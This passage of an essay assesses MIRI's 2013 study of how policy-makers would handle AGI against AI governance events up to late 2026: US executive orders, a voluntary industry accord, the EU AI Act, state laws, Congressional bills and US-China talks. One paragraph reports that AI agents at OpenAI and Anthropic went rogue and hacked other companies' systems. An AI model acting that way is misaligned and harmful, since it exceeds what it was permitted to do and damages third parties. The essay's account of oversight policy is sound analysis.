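AI Impacts' first four examples, however, amount to little more than one case, since all four concern the same technology and three involve the same man. They were Szilárd's patent, his other secrecy efforts, the letter to Roosevelt, and *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about a world with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts called the patent "a reasonably good example", three years after Sinick had rejected it. But the patent came only eleven years before the bomb, so it meets the fifteen-year condition only if Szilárd expected a longer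 wait. In a later, wider survey, the group spent about 30 minutes on each case, closer to Sinick's pace than to Grace's, and scored it from 0 to 10.

Muehlhauser returned to studying past forecasts after he left MIRI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which published his *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* In it, he tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. His main finding was that past forecasting exercises teach little of value, partly because many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. Sinick had run into the same problem in 2013 with a 1960 paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on machines that act too fast for people to stop them. Imprecision would also make it hard to test governments against a list of old warnings, since someone would first have to decide what each warning had predicted.

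One reader in 2013 had called the invention of nuclear weapons overwhelmingly the best case. Nine years later Ord (2022), a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, studied the development of the atomic bomb for insights that might apply to other world-changing technologies. He warned against using this history as a map, since chance plays a large part in such a process and it might not turn out the same way twice. He preferred to treat it as a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land. On that view, a past case can alert people to dangers and strategies they had not considered, but it cannot show how likely governments are to cope, which is what MIRI had hoped to learn.

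### Did the post influence any of this?

These later works resemble the 2013 project, but that is poor evidence that it influenced them. Anyone who wonders how society will handle a new technology is likely to look at nuclear weapons and ask which features of a case matter. The clearest link is MIRI itself, which employed Grace and published her reports. Even her work draws more on the planning project. She described her interview with Wellerstein as part of an investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems, which is a separate question from governments' competence.

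The post does not seem to have reached many people. In February 2014 Muehlhauser listed the nine most-visited pages among MIRI's strategic and explanatory writing of 2013, and the post on policy-makers was not among them. The listed pages had between about 3,500 and 15,500 visits each. He noted that the list favours older pages. It also excludes readers of the copy on Less Wrong, though that copy drew only a handful of comments.

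Years later, someone who had read a study on self-governance as a way to reduce technology risk came across the MIRI post. The reader found it interesting and told the study's author that the two were similar, since both dealt with AI governance and considered criteria for past cases. This is only one case, but it suggests that people could work on the same problem without knowing that MIRI had tried it.

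### MIRI turns to governments

In 2014 MIRI planned to leave most public outreach to others. Ten years later it announced that it would put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its objective is to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI systems. One reader who welcomed the change wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could adapt to work that needs quite different skills.

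The new strategy relies on the same governments whose competence MIRI had doubted. It is consistent with those doubts because the 2013 project studied what policy-makers would do by default, while MIRI now asks what they might do if someone persuades them. MIRI can hold this position without thinking more highly of governments than before. It concedes that persuading them will not be easy and calls this the most viable path, which is a judgement about the alternatives as much as about governments.

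The change alters which past cases are worth studying. In 2013 MIRI set smallpox aside and barely looked at the ozone problem, but an organisation that wants a worldwide agreement could usefully study who brought governments together in those cases and what made them agree. Szilárd's story is less encouraging, because a single physicist's refusal undid most of his secrecy campaign, and a shutdown of AI would likewise need every major power to hold to it. In his most famous warning, he and Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that the United States pursue them too.

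## Have governments handled AI as the findings suggested?

MIRI asked how well policy-makers would handle AGI without defining "well", and people who follow AI policy disagree about what it would mean. Some fear that governments will do too little, and others that they will do too much. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports both views. In September 2026, Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce AI's harms, while President Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

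One modest standard is that a government should be able to find out what the most powerful models can do and stop one that proves dangerous. This standard avoids much of this dispute. People who want fast progress may accept it more readily than detailed rules, because a government that can stop a model need not do so, though some would not trust officials with the power at all. Pessimists would ask for more, because a government could use the power too late. Most of the record so far concerns how governments have prepared for AGI, which is only part of handling it.

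### Did the warnings lead to action?

Carl Shulman's argument for hope was that visible signals would precede powerful AI, that leaders would respond with safety measures, and that the measures would be enough. Signals did appear. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These incidents were signs of both power and danger, and readers in 2013 had argued over which of the two "visible signals" meant. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

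Signals have therefore appeared, contrary to Muehlhauser's fear, though a sudden leap to much stronger systems is still possible. The incidents also resemble the early disasters that Yudkowsky said would have made him more optimistic if he had expected them.

The US government's response changed direction twice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the policy that followed as an effort to win the AI race, particularly against China, by removing obstacles such as burdensome regulation. In June 2026, Trump issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron,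 2026) treats this as a sharp change of course.

In September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and some companies were already taking some of the steps. It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

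Governments also built up expertise. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither institute began with the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models (The Framework, 2026). Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate such a model and order its withdrawal from the European market, so the EU comes close to the modest standard. But it cannot easily stop an American company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. By April 2026, the European Parliament and member states had broadly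 agreed to delay other parts of the Act until December 2027 and August 2028. That delay matters less for AGI because it covers high-risk uses, such as hiring, not general-purpose models.

American states have passed binding laws too. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor then proposed replacing her state's bill with the wording of California's law, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. In 2026 Illinois adopted what Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the country's strongest framework for AI accountability and safety.

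| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked | It did, on reporting |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Yes |
| California and Illinois laws | Enacted | Yes |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Current policy | No, it makes a request |
| September 2026 accord | Signed by six companies | No |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed | They would |
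| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | It would |

Shulman's argument now depends mostly on whether the measures are enough. In the earlier illustration, treating the first two steps as settled would raise the overall chance from about 51% to 80%. But this would count any safety measure as a success, however weak, and the weaker the measures, the less reason there is to give them an 80% chance of being enough. Muehlhauser expected them to fall short, and he has not yet been proved wrong.

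### What Congress has proposed

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators expected no movement on their own chamber's bills, including one for an AI "kill switch" and one to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

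*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) lists three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which would bring the United States up to the modest standard.

The bills differ in who would do the testing and what it would lead to. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests the June order has more force in practice than its wording implies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

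The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

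The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July, when Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original version. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, but a new law would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

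### Did the failures of 2008 recur?

Sinick thought some risks had gone unaddressed before the financial crisis because they fell to no existing agency. This partly fits AI, since there would be little need for a new regulator if an existing agency could already block a dangerous model. But officials have not assumed that somebody else would deal with AI. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, and it negotiated the December deadlines with the companies. The force is now responsible for dealing with AI, though it still relies on voluntary promises.

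States also wanted to regulate AI, and the White House tried to stop them. Trump signed an order in December 2025 indicating that his administration would challenge state AI laws in court. The administration then said it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill in Utah, even though its sponsor was a Republican and Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* described it as fairly light. This fight between levels of government over who was responsible differs from 2008, when nobody took responsibility.

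The causes MIRI took from Alan Blinder's book also include the "abysmal performance" of the rating agencies, which judged how safe mortgage securities were. This cause may match the handling of AI more closely, though Sinick did not make the comparison. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. Under the September accord, AI companies will likewise hire the auditors who check them. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also rely on independent organisations to verify models, and the same problem could arise if developers choose and pay those organisations. The SAFE AI Act largely avoids this problem because government staff would do the testing.

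Overconfidence is harder to judge. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Yet his administration had already asked to examine models before release, so it had not ignored the danger. Whether it neglected a tail risk depends on how large that risk is, which people still dispute. Brooksley Born's warnings about borrowing look good partly because the crash came. With AI, people have to judge the decisions before they know the outcome, so nobody can yet show that officials were overconfident.

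### Profit and the incentive to avoid disaster

MIRI expected policy-makers to have strong personal incentives to solve the AGI problem. It contrasted this with 2008, when many people in finance had no incentive to prevent the crisis and some key figures received large bonuses. Since then the two cases have come to look more alike. Spending on data centres has lifted the American economy and the stock market. The Straits Times reports that leaders and backers of AI companies gave heavily in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Leaders can therefore gain from rapid AI development long before they suffer from any disaster. The donations do not prove that money softened the accord, because Trump had other reasons to favour the industry, including growth and competition with China.

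Some people who profit from AI don't want it to develop as fast as possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been one of the most prominent people calling for a slowdown, according to Rugaber and colleagues. On the day he signed the accord, he said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

One reader in 2013 expected that the people best placed to see the danger would have the most to lose by acting on it. That may be true, but Amodei has spoken up anyway. Company leaders also have a reason to ask for rules instead of simply stopping, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and would lose less under a rule that bound them all. A leader can sincerely ask for a slower pace and still keep racing until there is a rule.

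A less generous explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. For instance, a leading AI company could meet expensive testing rules more easily than a newcomer. But a general slowdown would hold back the leading companies too, and a rule that benefits the company asking for it can still reduce the danger. Lawmakers can check for capture by asking which developers a rule covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, aimed its oversight at the largest developers and the most advanced models.

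Companies also made many of the main safety decisions themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before Trump signed the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "sometimes" meant not training a model. The accord left each company to set its own internal standards. MIRI had narrowed its question from elites to policy-makers in 2013, which left out the people who made these choices. The 2013 findings therefore provide little evidence about whether competing companies will hold back when no government requires it.

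### Coordination with China

In September 2026 Trump described something close to the race with China that James Miller had feared in 2013. He said the AI competition would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". He was reluctant to cooperate much, saying "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), President Xi Jinping urged safeguards at their White House meeting that month, while Trump resisted curbs.

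The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They acted earlier than Washington and Moscow, which agreed on their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But neither government has explained how the military agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a way to check compliance, each side must largely trust the other.

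Competition continued alongside the talks. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the meeting, Trump and Xi still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They also discussed superintelligence, but without defining the term precisely.

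People who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about whether limiting chip exports is a good way to handle them. A larger American lead could give American companies time to slow down and make their systems safe. It could also convince China's leaders that they must catch up quickly and make them less willing to share information about dangerous models. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the United States uses its lead to slow down, and so far Trump has treated the lead as a reason not to slow down.

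### Match, prediction and influence

Governments did better than a pessimist in 2013 might have feared. Experts took about thirty years to agree about climate change, but the EU imposed duties on general-purpose AI models less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while experts still disagreed about the danger. This comparison makes governments look somewhat faster than they were, since I. J. Good had described self-improving machines in 1965. Within about eighteen months, the Trump administration went from removing obstacles to AI to asking for pre-release testing, and members of Congress have turned vague worries into detailed bills.

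The findings match events only in part. The lack of a regulator and the difficulty of coordinating fit what Sinick described, but the speed of the European response and the number of officials who wanted to act do not. Some match was likely in any case, because Blinder listed seven causes of the financial crisis, and anyone looking for seven kinds of failure in a large and hurried area of policy will probably find a few.

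MIRI did not really predict these events. It concluded that the financial crisis gave "some small reason to be concerned", which is compatible with almost any outcome. Muehlhauser's "probably not" was clearer, but he gave that answer before the case studies, and it has not yet been decisively tested. A real prediction would have been, for instance, that the US government would rely on voluntary promises after the first serious incidents. Miller's fear of a race with China was the closest to a specific prediction, but it was not based on the historical cases.

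There is no known evidence that the project influenced any of these laws or agreements. Lawmakers had more immediate reasons to act, including the hacking incidents and voters' fears. They could have developed the same worries by reading the news, without having heard of MIRI.
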